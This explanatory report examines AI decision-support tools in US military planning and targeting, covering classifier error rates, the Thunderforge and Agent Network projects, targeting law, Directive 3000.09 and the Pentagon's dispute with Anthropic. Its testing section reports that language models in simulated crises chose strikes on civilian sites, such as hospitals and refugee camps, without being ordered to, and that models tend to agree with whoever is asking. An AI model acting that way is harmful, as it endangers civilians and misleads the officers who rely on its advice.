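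The main obstacle they identify is data. Counts of shells, working lorries and available drivers often exist only in the spreadsheets of individual units. The war with Iran seems to have made this problem more pressing. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the war had shown the need for a better view of the munitions inventory, according to ExecutiveGov. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that U.S. Transportation Command, which moves forces and supplies around the world, had technical experts work alongside its operators to prototype the apps during the war. The number of prototypes is good evidence of demand, but not of how well any of the apps forecast a shortage.

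### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The second case is the deliberate planning of air attacks, which is much larger in scale because one cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets. The table follows the official timetable and gives the role Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose for software at each stage.

| Hours before execution | What the staff do | Proposed role for software |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into directions for air operations | Outside the study |
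| 60 to 36 | Develop and rank targets | One current database in place of separate spreadsheets and slides |
| 48 to 18 | Choose a weapon for each target | Collect data on weapons, aircraft and crews, while people make the judgment |
| 48 to 18 | Assign aircraft and schedule missions | Draft the whole schedule for people to review |
| 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders | Generate the orders for people to approve |
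| From 0 | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Outside the study |
| During and after | Assess the results | Outside the study, as Maven and similar tools already help |

In the second stage, staffs at different commands often work on separate copies of the target list. If new information moves a building from that list to the no-strike list, an officer with an old copy may still plan to attack it. A shared database could prevent this by giving everyone the correction at once. It would spread a mistaken entry just as quickly, so a second person needs to check each change.

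Choosing weapons is the one task in the study that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is unlikely to do reliably. Even gathering the facts for that choice is difficult. They describe a target that requires four missiles of a type that only qualified pilots may use. A squadron has two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. The mission looks feasible, but an optimiser applies only the limits that someone has entered, and if the database has no field for the pilots' qualifications, the software cannot determine whether they may fly it.

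The study expects the most from algorithms in scheduling. Adding one target late can mean taking an aircraft from another mission, finding it a tanker and an escort, and then replacing those elsewhere. Planners can seldom work through all these changes in time, so the target list closes 36 hours before execution. The study estimates that with software, drafting a schedule would take minutes and reviewing it perhaps a few hours, compared with 12 to 18 hours now. The 12-to-18-hour figure comes from a 2005 dissertation by Air Force officers, although a 2024 Air Force manual gives much the same timeline. The estimate for software is based on an analogy with parcel companies, and nobody has measured it on a real air plan.

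Removing the 36-hour deadline would help human review in some ways and weaken it in others. Staff could drop a target at the last moment because a family had moved in, without disrupting the rest of the schedule. They could also add a target only 20 hours before the attack, leaving time for fewer people to examine it. The deadline exists because scheduling is hard, but it also guarantees some time to reconsider. If software makes the deadline unnecessary, commanders would have to set aside that time deliberately.

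Much of the text in the final orders has a rigid format that existing tools can fill in. The study suggests using language models for the accompanying instructions, which people read, and for preparing versions for allies. It keeps this role narrow to limit invented content, and rejects using one "massive, likely-to-hallucinate" model for everything.

The Air Force already has several planning programs for parts of this work. Only one of the newer ones, a suite called KRADOS, appears to be running on live data in operations centres.

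Sankar has claimed a far larger gain than the one in the study. According to Clubic, he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming eight-hour days and five-day weeks, the work per strike has fallen from four hours to about 14 seconds. Nobody can examine a target in that time, so he may have been counting only the work of assigning weapons and times, which would leave out most of what a reviewer would care about.

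### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Thunderforge is the main public American project to combine language models with simulation for planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, gave Scale AI a prototype contract. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale would provide the agents, Anduril would provide its Lattice software, which combines sensor data, and Microsoft would provide a language model. The first users were to be the Indo-Pacific and European commands. Defense One (2025) reported that they wanted help with campaign plans and with dividing resources across a theatre.

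The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". In outline, a language model drafts a course of action, a simulation plays it out, and an agent revises the draft in light of the result, a cycle that can repeat many times. This could expose a plan that depends on a single road, but it could also produce plans that succeed only because of flaws in the simulator. If the simulator does not model traffic jams, repeated revision may favour sending every lorry down the shortest road, since the simulation would show no delay. A planner would have to know what the simulator leaves out, because good results would not reveal it, even across a thousand runs.

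The project's progress is hard to establish. In January 2026, Scale employees Tadross and Jonker (2026) still used the future tense, writing in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight. They also described people moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". For planning, this would presumably mean that agents keep revising a plan while a person watches, instead of waiting for approval of each change.

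By October 2026 the technology was reportedly in use at both commands, and planning teams using it had completed mission analysis 36 percent faster with equal or better quality. The evidence for the deployment and the speed comes from publicity by the vendor, Scale AI. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays the claims from a Breaking Defense item about a Scale AI e-book, and identifies the tester only as "a leading defense research organization". The 36 percent figure also appears in the title of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's site.

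That advertisement also broadens the claim to a promised 36 percent cut in "strategic and operational planning time." Mission analysis, in which staff work out what their orders require, is only an early part of planning. If it took 10 hours of a 40-hour process, cutting it by 36 percent would save 3.6 hours, or 9 percent of the total. To judge the quality of the work, outsiders would need to know how many teams took part, who marked their plans, and whether the markers could tell which teams had used the software.

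A second project, Agent Network, links planning more closely to attacks. The Pentagon announced it in January 2026 as decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Defense One, 2026). The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. By June, three regional commands were involved. The Department of War said in a release that agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds", and that the network does not autonomously select or strike targets. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the agents' power and governance. Like a tool that ranks targets, the agents influence which options a commander considers.

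Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say in passing that China is experimenting with decision support at both the strategic and tactical levels. They do not describe how any Chinese system drafts or tests a plan.

### How a plan can settle the choice of target

A forecast about supplies can become a decision about what to attack. In an extension of the ammunition example, the invented battalion's commander wants to delay an enemy column for three days. A language model drafts two courses of action. In the first, the battalion fires 400 shells a day at an empty stretch of road ahead of the column. In the second, aircraft destroy a town bridge that the column has to cross.

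In the simulation, the guns run out of ammunition on day 3. The language model writes that the first option "cannot be sustained", and the staff drop it. The commander chooses the bridge, which then goes onto the target list.

An analyst then confirms that this is the right bridge and that the column is heading for it. Others estimate how many people live nearby, a lawyer gives advice, and an officer approves the strike. They may all do their work well, but each is considering whether to attack this bridge, and by now nobody is asking whether shelling an empty road would have been enough.

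The battalion actually has 800 shells, because a delivery of 200 arrived the night before, after the unit had sent its report. With 800, the guns can fire for all three days if the first two convoys arrive, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. A commander might reasonably still prefer the bridge to a plan with a 36 percent chance of running short. But the wrong stock figure made the bridge seem like the only workable option, and with a second option available, the danger to the town could count against it.

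The officer who approves the strike could have outside information, time, competence and authority and still miss this error, because the information is about the bridge and the mistake is in an ammunition report for an option the staff have already discarded. A substantive check would have to happen earlier, when the staff compare the options.

A planner checking at that stage would first need the time of the stock report, and could phone the battalion to confirm it. The planner would also need to know who set the firing rate at 400 shells a day, how many lorries the simulation assumed, and what chance it gave each convoy of arriving. If an optimiser was used, the planner would need to know its objective, since a program set to save ammunition will tend to favour the bridge regardless of the effect on the town. The simulator's own output should be available beside the language model's summary,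 because "cannot be sustained" is a much stronger claim than "200 shells short on day 3".

Options missing from the machine's list, such as having engineers block a road with felled trees, are harder to spot than bad inputs. An officer can look for them by writing down some options before seeing the list.

The planner can also change an input and run the simulation again. Here, adding 200 shells removes the shortage if the convoys arrive. If status reports are often off by 200 shells, the forecast is too uncertain to justify dropping the option.

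## How accurate the components are in tests

A planner who doubts a forecast needs to know how often the software behind it is wrong. Testers mostly measure error rates separately for each component. Classifiers are the easiest to test because testers can use images in which every object has already been identified. Plans are harder to score because there is rarely one right answer.

### Three measures of a classifier

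Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a classifier gives these results:

| | Flagged as launchers | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All objects | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real launchers that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of other objects that it flags by mistake, here 495 of 9,900, or 5 percent. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 585, or about 15 percent. Precision is low because launchers are rare, as in the valley with the farm lorries.

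Press reports usually give a single figure for "accuracy", which often means the share of all objects that the software classifies correctly. Here that is 9,495 of 10,000, or about 95 percent, which is lower than the 99 percent a program would score if it never flagged anything.

A classifier with 15 percent precision can still be useful. An analyst who checks every flag examines 585 objects instead of 10,000, and those 585 include 90 of the 100 launchers. It is dangerous, however, to treat a flag as a confirmed launcher. At the same sensitivity, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

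Police in Roseville, California, have had the same problem with cameras that read number plates and send an alert when a wanted vehicle passes. The cameras sent them 1,427 alerts in 2023 and 2024. In 71 percent of the alerts about stolen vehicles or felonies, the system had misread the plate, according to *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026). The cameras might still read nearly all plates correctly. Few passing cars are stolen, so even rare misreadings can produce more false alerts than correct ones.

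Precision rises where real targets are common. Manson told Bateman that some people expect to accept less reliable algorithms in a war in the Pacific, because commercial ships would have had time to leave a declared area of sea and everything still there would essentially be hostile. If 90 of 100 vessels in such an area were warships, the classifier above would flag 81 of them and perhaps one other vessel, so about 99 percent of its flags would be right. But that figure assumes that most civilian ships have left, which the classifier does not establish. A fishing boat whose crew never heard the warning is as likely to be wrongly flagged as before.

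### Figures for Maven's classifiers

The earliest published figure comes from a week after combat trials of Maven's first algorithm began in December 2017. The algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which credits Defense One. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in this period, and that special operators in Somalia, where the team also deployed algorithms that year, found the software useless and disconnected it.

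Both accounts could be right, even if they concern the same software. Suppose a video shows 100 objects, and the algorithm labels 80 of them correctly but also puts 90 labels on things that aren't there. It has found 80 percent of the objects, but only 80 of its 170 labels, or 47 percent, are right. The algorithms in Somalia made this kind of mistake when they labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book.

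The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* relates that Maven's success rate in identifying objects was roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for the analysts who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. It is unclear what these percentages measure. If 60 percent is sensitivity, Maven missed two objects in five, and its false alarm rate is unknown. If it is precision, three in five of Maven's flags were right, far better than in the launcher example. Either way, the analysts did better, but they were still wrong about one time in six, so human answers are not a perfect standard for judging the software.

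Accuracy falls sharply when conditions change. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate dropped below 30 percent, according to Pentagon data that Air Force Times cites from the same Bloomberg report. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan reached only 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, according to *Point, click, destroy*. The review adds that long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area 20 kilometres by 20 would contain 4,000 incorrect detections. Maven's precision could still be high or low, depending on the number of correct detections.

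Software can also fail without any drop in its confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an Air Force trial in 2021 in which this happened. An experimental program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. By Simpson's estimate, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but confident that it was right 90 percent of the time.

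With scores like these, a threshold would let through most wrong detections along with the right ones. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. More varied images would help, but they are hard to get. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* explains that a carmaker can photograph pedestrians from every side, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, so researchers increasingly add artificial images. Testers would still need real pictures from the new angle to learn whether the artificial ones help.

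Simpson was speaking off a rough figure for one experimental program, and retellings have exaggerated it. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson described a test with a different sensor.

Maven's developers replace algorithms often, so all these figures are out of date. In 2021 and 2022 they cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A percentage from 2024 applies only to the versions and terrain tested, and later versions may be much better. Maven's training images came mostly from deserts, so its classifiers may do better over Iran than they did over Ukraine, though that is only a guess.

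Newer official statements do not settle how accurate the software is. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's imagery work, claims on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its software can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", a phrase too vague to compare with the 60 percent figure. One of the people running the programme told The Cipher Brief that latency, the delay before the models produce detections, had improved by 80 percent in a year. That is a gain in speed and doesn't show that the labels are more accurate.

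The agency has set up an accreditation scheme that could eventually fill the gap. The scheme has formal criteria for accuracy, reliability and security, and a standard "model card" that records the main facts about a model. One of the first two models accredited is from Maven, according to MeriTalk. An analyst with access to the card would want it to list sensitivity and precision separately for each type of terrain and weather. In 2026 Air Force Times was still quoting the 60 and 84 percent figures from two years earlier.

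### Language models in simulated crises

Planning problems rarely have a single correct answer, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries and counted the actions they take. In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues scored how far the models escalated a crisis. Drinkall adapted this design in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) to examine which targets the models choose.

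In each run, copies of the same model control six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country picks three actions from a list of 30, which ranges from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Another component, the "world model", then summarises what happened, and the countries respond. Of the 15 strikes on the list, five hit military targets, five hit "dual-use" sites, and five hit purely civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Dual-use sites, such as bridges and power stations, are used by both civilians and armed forces and may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

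Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 on a crisis set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model had 30 runs, ten per region.

| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

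In each run, six countries choose three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about once in 73 choices. These strikes were concentrated in certain runs. Gemini-2.5's average implies 27 civilian strikes in total, all in five of its 30 runs, for an average of more than five per affected run. That average was about five for LLaMA-3.1 and between four and five for GPT-4o. The models therefore differed mainly in how many of their runs included civilian strikes, and much less in the number of strikes per affected run.

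If one run in six contains a civilian strike, a tester who runs the model five times has a 40 percent chance of seeing none, so brief testing is risky. Even 30 runs leave a lot of uncertainty. The difference in strikes per run between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 is statistically significant, but GPT-4o's figure is not clearly different from either. The region had little effect on civilian strikes.

Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian strike an expected number of civilian deaths, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a model one question at a time would miss this rise, which is a particular concern for agents that repeatedly revise a plan, as Thunderforge's are meant to do.

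The set-up may have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, because half of the available actions were strikes. Human players did not face the same crisis, so the study cannot show whether officers would have chosen better. The simulated countries also lacked the institutions that review a proposed attack before it happens. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with an expected toll of 35 civilians went as high as the defense secretary for approval. All five civilian options in the simulation exceed that toll, but no one had to approve them.

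It is doubtful how far these results apply to the models now in use. All three tested models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the Pentagon has since changed its suppliers. Drinkall argues that the risks could plausibly persist in models retrained for military use, because harmful associations are hard to remove. However, LLaMA-3.1 had nearly four times as many civilian strikes per run as Gemini-2.5, so the choice of model still matters, and there is little reason to expect a successor to have the same rate as either.

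The results are also weak evidence of how models perform at narrower staff work, such as searching a database or condensing reports. Choosing actions for a country is a very different task, and Wood and colleagues warn that the problems of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another. Other tests are closer to staff work. Drinkall describes one, called COA-GPT, that measures how quickly a model drafts courses of action, how well they fit the strategy and how the model responds to a commander's comments. Another gives models unlawful targeting orders and counts refusals. A high refusal rate would be reassuring about explicit orders, but the models in the crisis simulations picked an attack on a hospital from a list without being ordered to.

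Counting strikes on civilians would not reveal some mundane mistakes in staff work. In Air Force tests, for example, AI-drafted plans matched infrared-guided weapons to targets without accounting for cloud, as an officer explained in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

Manson mentions a different weakness from the one Bateman raises, which is that models tend to agree with the person asking. An officer who asks "Why is the northern road the best route?" may get a persuasive argument for that road even if it is a bad choice. One safeguard she describes is to have the model check its answer before showing it. This may catch slips, but if the model has no information about a washed-out bridge, checking the answer will probably not reveal the problem.

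### Checking a simulator against events

The figure of 221 deaths for a strike on a residential city is an average of three past attacks, so it is less exact than it looks. Drinkall warns that it ignores factors such as population density and the time of day. The figure is useful for comparing models, but much less useful for predicting deaths. Logistics simulators can also produce figures that look more exact than they are.

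*Validation* means checking whether a simulator represents the real world well enough for its intended use. *Verification* is the separate check that the program does the calculations its designers intended. A simulator that correctly subtracts shells from stocks passes verification even if it assumes that lorries never break down.

Testers can validate a supply simulator against records of past operations. They give it only what the staff knew on the first day of an operation, have it forecast the stocks on the third day, and compare the forecast with the actual counts. They need many operations, including some that the developers did not use to adjust the simulator, or they would only be measuring how well it reproduces cases it was built to fit. The simulator's probabilities also need calibrating, like a classifier's confidence scores, so that about 80 of every 100 convoys with a forecast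 80 percent chance of arriving do arrive.

A logistics simulator has to be validated against records that resemble its intended use. One that forecasts deliveries well in peacetime exercises may do badly when an enemy is shelling the road. Wartime records are better, but the next enemy may attack different roads or use different weapons. Simulators are therefore validated for a particular purpose, and one fit for planning a week's fuel in Germany may need a new check before it is used on a Pacific island.

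Running a simulation more times reduces its random error but does not correct wrong inputs. In the artillery example, the battalion ran short on the second day if its first convoy failed, and the simulation used a 20 percent chance of that. An estimate from *n* random runs has a typical error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / *n*), which is 4 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.4 with 10,000. After 10,000 runs, the staff might see "20.0 percent" on the screen, but if convoys on that road arrive only 60 percent of the time, the true risk is 40 percent.

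A simulator's structure can be wrong even when every input is right. When the battalion had 800 shells, it needed both of the first two convoys, and the simulator calculated the chance of both arriving as 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, which assumes that they succeed or fail independently. If both depend on whether the same bridge survives, they arrive together or not at all, and the chance is 80 percent. The simulator therefore understates this plan's chance of success. For a plan that needs only one of the two convoys, the same assumption would overstate it, giving 96 percent instead of 80.

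### How errors combine

A combined system can turn a doubtful detection into a firm plan. The following example is based on how the components work, not on a test, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a classifier with 15 percent precision flags 20 objects in a valley as launchers. On average, three of them are real. Analysts should reject many of the 20, but they are too busy and pass them all on as "possible launchers". A language model then condenses the day's reports into a page and writes that the enemy has 20 launchers in the valley. The summary matches the reports on the number and place but omits the word "possible".

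A planner then asks whether the artillery battalion can destroy the 20 reported launchers. The language model passes that number to the simulator, which allows 40 shells per launcher, or 800 in total. The battalion has 600, so the system reports that it is 200 shells short. But probably only three of the 20 objects are launchers, and destroying three would take 120 shells. Because of the error, the staff may drop a workable plan or ask for aircraft to attack all 20 objects.

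The simulator can give a wrong result because it receives a plain number, with no indication that the number came from doubtful detections. The usual component tests might not catch this. The classifier could have 90 percent sensitivity, the summary could score well for clarity, and the simulator's arithmetic is correct. An out-of-date database entry could pass through the system in the same way.

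The simulator could instead receive 20 objects, each with a 15 percent chance of being a launcher. About 98 percent of runs would then include six launchers or fewer, which would require at most 240 shells, so there would be no shortage. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. If all 20 objects are the same kind of lorry, which the classifier regularly mislabels as a launcher, there may be no launchers at all.

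Passing along the classifier's confidence score would work only if the score were reliable in that valley. In Simpson's trial, the program gave its detections a confidence of 90 percent, but about 25 percent were right, so a summary that repeated the score would have misled its reader.

One component can expose another's mistake. For example, a simulation of the enemy's supplies might show that the valley's only road could not carry enough crews, fuel and reloads for twenty launchers. As with reports that agree on Maven's map, this helps only if the supply estimate was made independently of the launcher count.

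Nobody can calculate the reliability of a combined system by multiplying the scores of its parts. Three components that are each right 90 percent of the time would make a system that is right 73 percent of the time only if their errors were independent and any single error spoiled the result. A better test would use a landscape in which the testers know every object. They would run the whole system once with the classifier's detections and once with a correct list of the objects, then compare the two plans. They could also check each handover between components to see where a word like "possible" was dropped.

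## What laws, directives and contracts require of the human

An officer has duties under the law of armed conflict before ordering an attack, whatever software the officer uses. These duties apply even if the officer reads that there are 20 launchers in a valley and never learns that the analysts wrote "possible". Pentagon policy, company contracts and proposals for new rules add requirements, but most of these concern autonomous weapons.

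### The duties in attack

The fullest list of these duties is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts the basic duties as binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) summarises these duties as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians and taking feasible precautions. The table applies the Protocol's more detailed version to the lorry beside the farmhouse.

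| Duty | What it requires of someone who relies on software |
|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | Look for evidence beyond the label, such as a radar image or a report from someone who knows the farm |
| Choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm | Look beyond a ranking by time to strike, which may put the largest bomb first |
| Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Find out who may be in the farmhouse, and consider how little the attack gains if the object is a farm lorry |
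| Where several targets offer a similar advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least | Reconsider options that the staff or the software dropped |
| Cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military, or the harm excessive | Keep watching, and have a way to stop an order that Maven has already sent |

The first three duties fall on everyone who "plan[s] or decide[s] upon" an attack, not only the officer who gives final approval. The fourth would have applied to the staff who chose between shelling an empty road and destroying a town bridge. If both options would have delayed the column for about as long, the law favoured shelling the road, but the commander did not see that choice because the ammunition count was wrong.

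"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty to verify is therefore a duty to make an effort. An officer who checks carefully but is wrong has not broken it, while one who checks nothing may have, even if the target turns out to be a real launcher.

Better software can raise the legal standard by making more checks feasible. An officer under fire could reasonably do without a radar image when it was on a terminal in another building. With Maven, the image may be a few clicks away, so not looking at it is harder to justify.

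If speed counts as one of the circumstances, it can reduce the checking required. A moving launcher may leave before anyone can get a second opinion. An office building will usually still be there the next day, so a commander who allows 72 seconds to review it has chosen to hurry. The treaty has no rule on how far an attacker's choice to hurry can excuse a missing check.

A government could also argue that it verified its targets in advance by testing the classifier. That would be reasonable only if the tests took place in similar terrain where real targets were about as common, which was not the case for the valley with few launchers. The Protocol also requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is a civilian and that a house or school is in civilian use. It sets no percentage for doubt, but a flag with a 15 percent chance of being right, as in that valley, surely leaves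 the attacker in doubt.

Supporters of these systems expect them to make attacks more lawful. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, states that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". This could plausibly happen if, for example, a tired officer notices a hospital on a shared map or fresh imagery shows that a family has moved into a building. The memorandum offers no evidence that it happens in practice.

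According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the rules that protect civilians. The same concern applies to decision-support systems if the person approving an attack has no realistic chance of noticing an error.

### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

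The directive mainly regulates design. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not contain the phrase "human in the loop." Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will always make the final decision therefore goes further than the directive.

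The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2016, American diplomats called the wording deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A Patriot crew facing a salvo of missiles may only need to decide when to switch on auto-fire, while an attack on a building with people inside would presumably require more judgment.

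Other provisions come closer to making a substantive check possible. Testing must be realistic, controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and relevant staff must be able to examine the data sources. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgment, and operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off. These rules support operators' competence and give them some power to stop the machine, but none sets a minimum time for review or requires information from outside the system.

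The directive may not cover decision-support software at all. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven carries no weapon. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that alerts an operator to potential targets or ranks targets already selected, provided the operator keeps control over target selection. The Pentagon's dictionary also counts the related equipment a weapon needs as part of a weapon system. A lawyer could therefore argue that Maven becomes part of a weapon system once it sends fire orders directly to the system that commands the guns.

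If that argument succeeded, Maven would fall under the rules on testing and training, but not under the senior review. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the requirement for urgent military need. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review because an operator selects the targets. The exemption depends on the operator's choice being a real safeguard, which is in doubt when the operator accepts a machine's list of targets.

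The directive also aims to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Suppose an officer mistakes the farm lorry for a launcher and orders a strike, and the missile hits it. The definition could be read to include or exclude this strike, because the officer chose that vehicle but never meant to attack a farmer. The safeguards seem to have been written more for weapons that stray than for mistaken advice.

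A human selection can also go out of date. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave a semi-autonomous weapon to attack it. Just Security describes a case in which a commander approves a formation as a target, but the tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks. It is also unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps.

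The directive applies only to the Pentagon, so it does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating". According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he cited lessons from Iran and planned space-based interceptors, which would have to hit a missile within about 90 seconds of launch. NSPM-11 then required an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon does not seem to have publicly announced a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

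The order requires the update to respect the chain of command and to fit a policy of faster adoption, under which systems must also be reliable and controllable. It does not instruct the Pentagon to keep the phrase about human judgment. In the memorandum, "controllability" means being able to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which a person on the loop could do without approving any single attack.

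### Meaningful human control and the talks in Geneva

Many campaigners want rules that require "meaningful human control". Just Security considers this phrase as ambiguous as the American one, which calls for "appropriate" levels of "judgment", but the two suggest different requirements. "Control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does, whereas someone can exercise "judgment" before launch and have no influence afterwards. "Meaningful" also seems to rule out an empty approval, while an "appropriate" level could be quite low in an emergency. Still, a government could call a five-second review meaningful unless the rule specified what the reviewer must know and be able to do.

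Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding.

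The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

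About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. The vote showed support for a treaty, but the Assembly cannot impose one on states that refuse to join.

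Decision support falls largely outside these talks because they concern autonomous weapons, and software that proposes a target for a person to approve is not an autonomous weapon. A treaty banning such weapons could make a nominal human check more attractive, because a single click might be enough to exempt a system. To prevent that, negotiators would have to define human intervention by what the person can actually find out and refuse.

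The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader and expressly includes decision-support systems. States that endorse it agree, among other things, that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. This commitment addresses the reviewer's problem more directly than Directive 3000.09 does, but the declaration is voluntary and has no means of enforcement.

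### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also restrict how the military uses its model. To end such restrictions, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 directed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. Under such terms, only the government's legal obligations limit how it uses the model. The terms do not give anyone a right or a duty to review a target.

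Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, insisted on keeping restrictions on the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, both of which it considered unsafe. The Pentagon replied that it had to be free to use acquired technology for any lawful purpose and would not let private vendors dictate operations. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* describes both positions.

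Both sides had serious reasons. A commander needs to know that a tool will work in the middle of an operation, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and the law on autonomous weapons has so few restrictions that requiring a use to be "lawful" rules out little. A company is also normally free to refuse to sell a product for a use it thinks unsafe, and the government can buy elsewhere.

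On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply its technology. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, noted that using the act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

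Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the government had relied on two legal powers. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for the company on four of its five claims, finding that the government had punished it for public criticism and given it no chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its vendor, but found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems and that its technology was no riskier than "any other 'black box'" model, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

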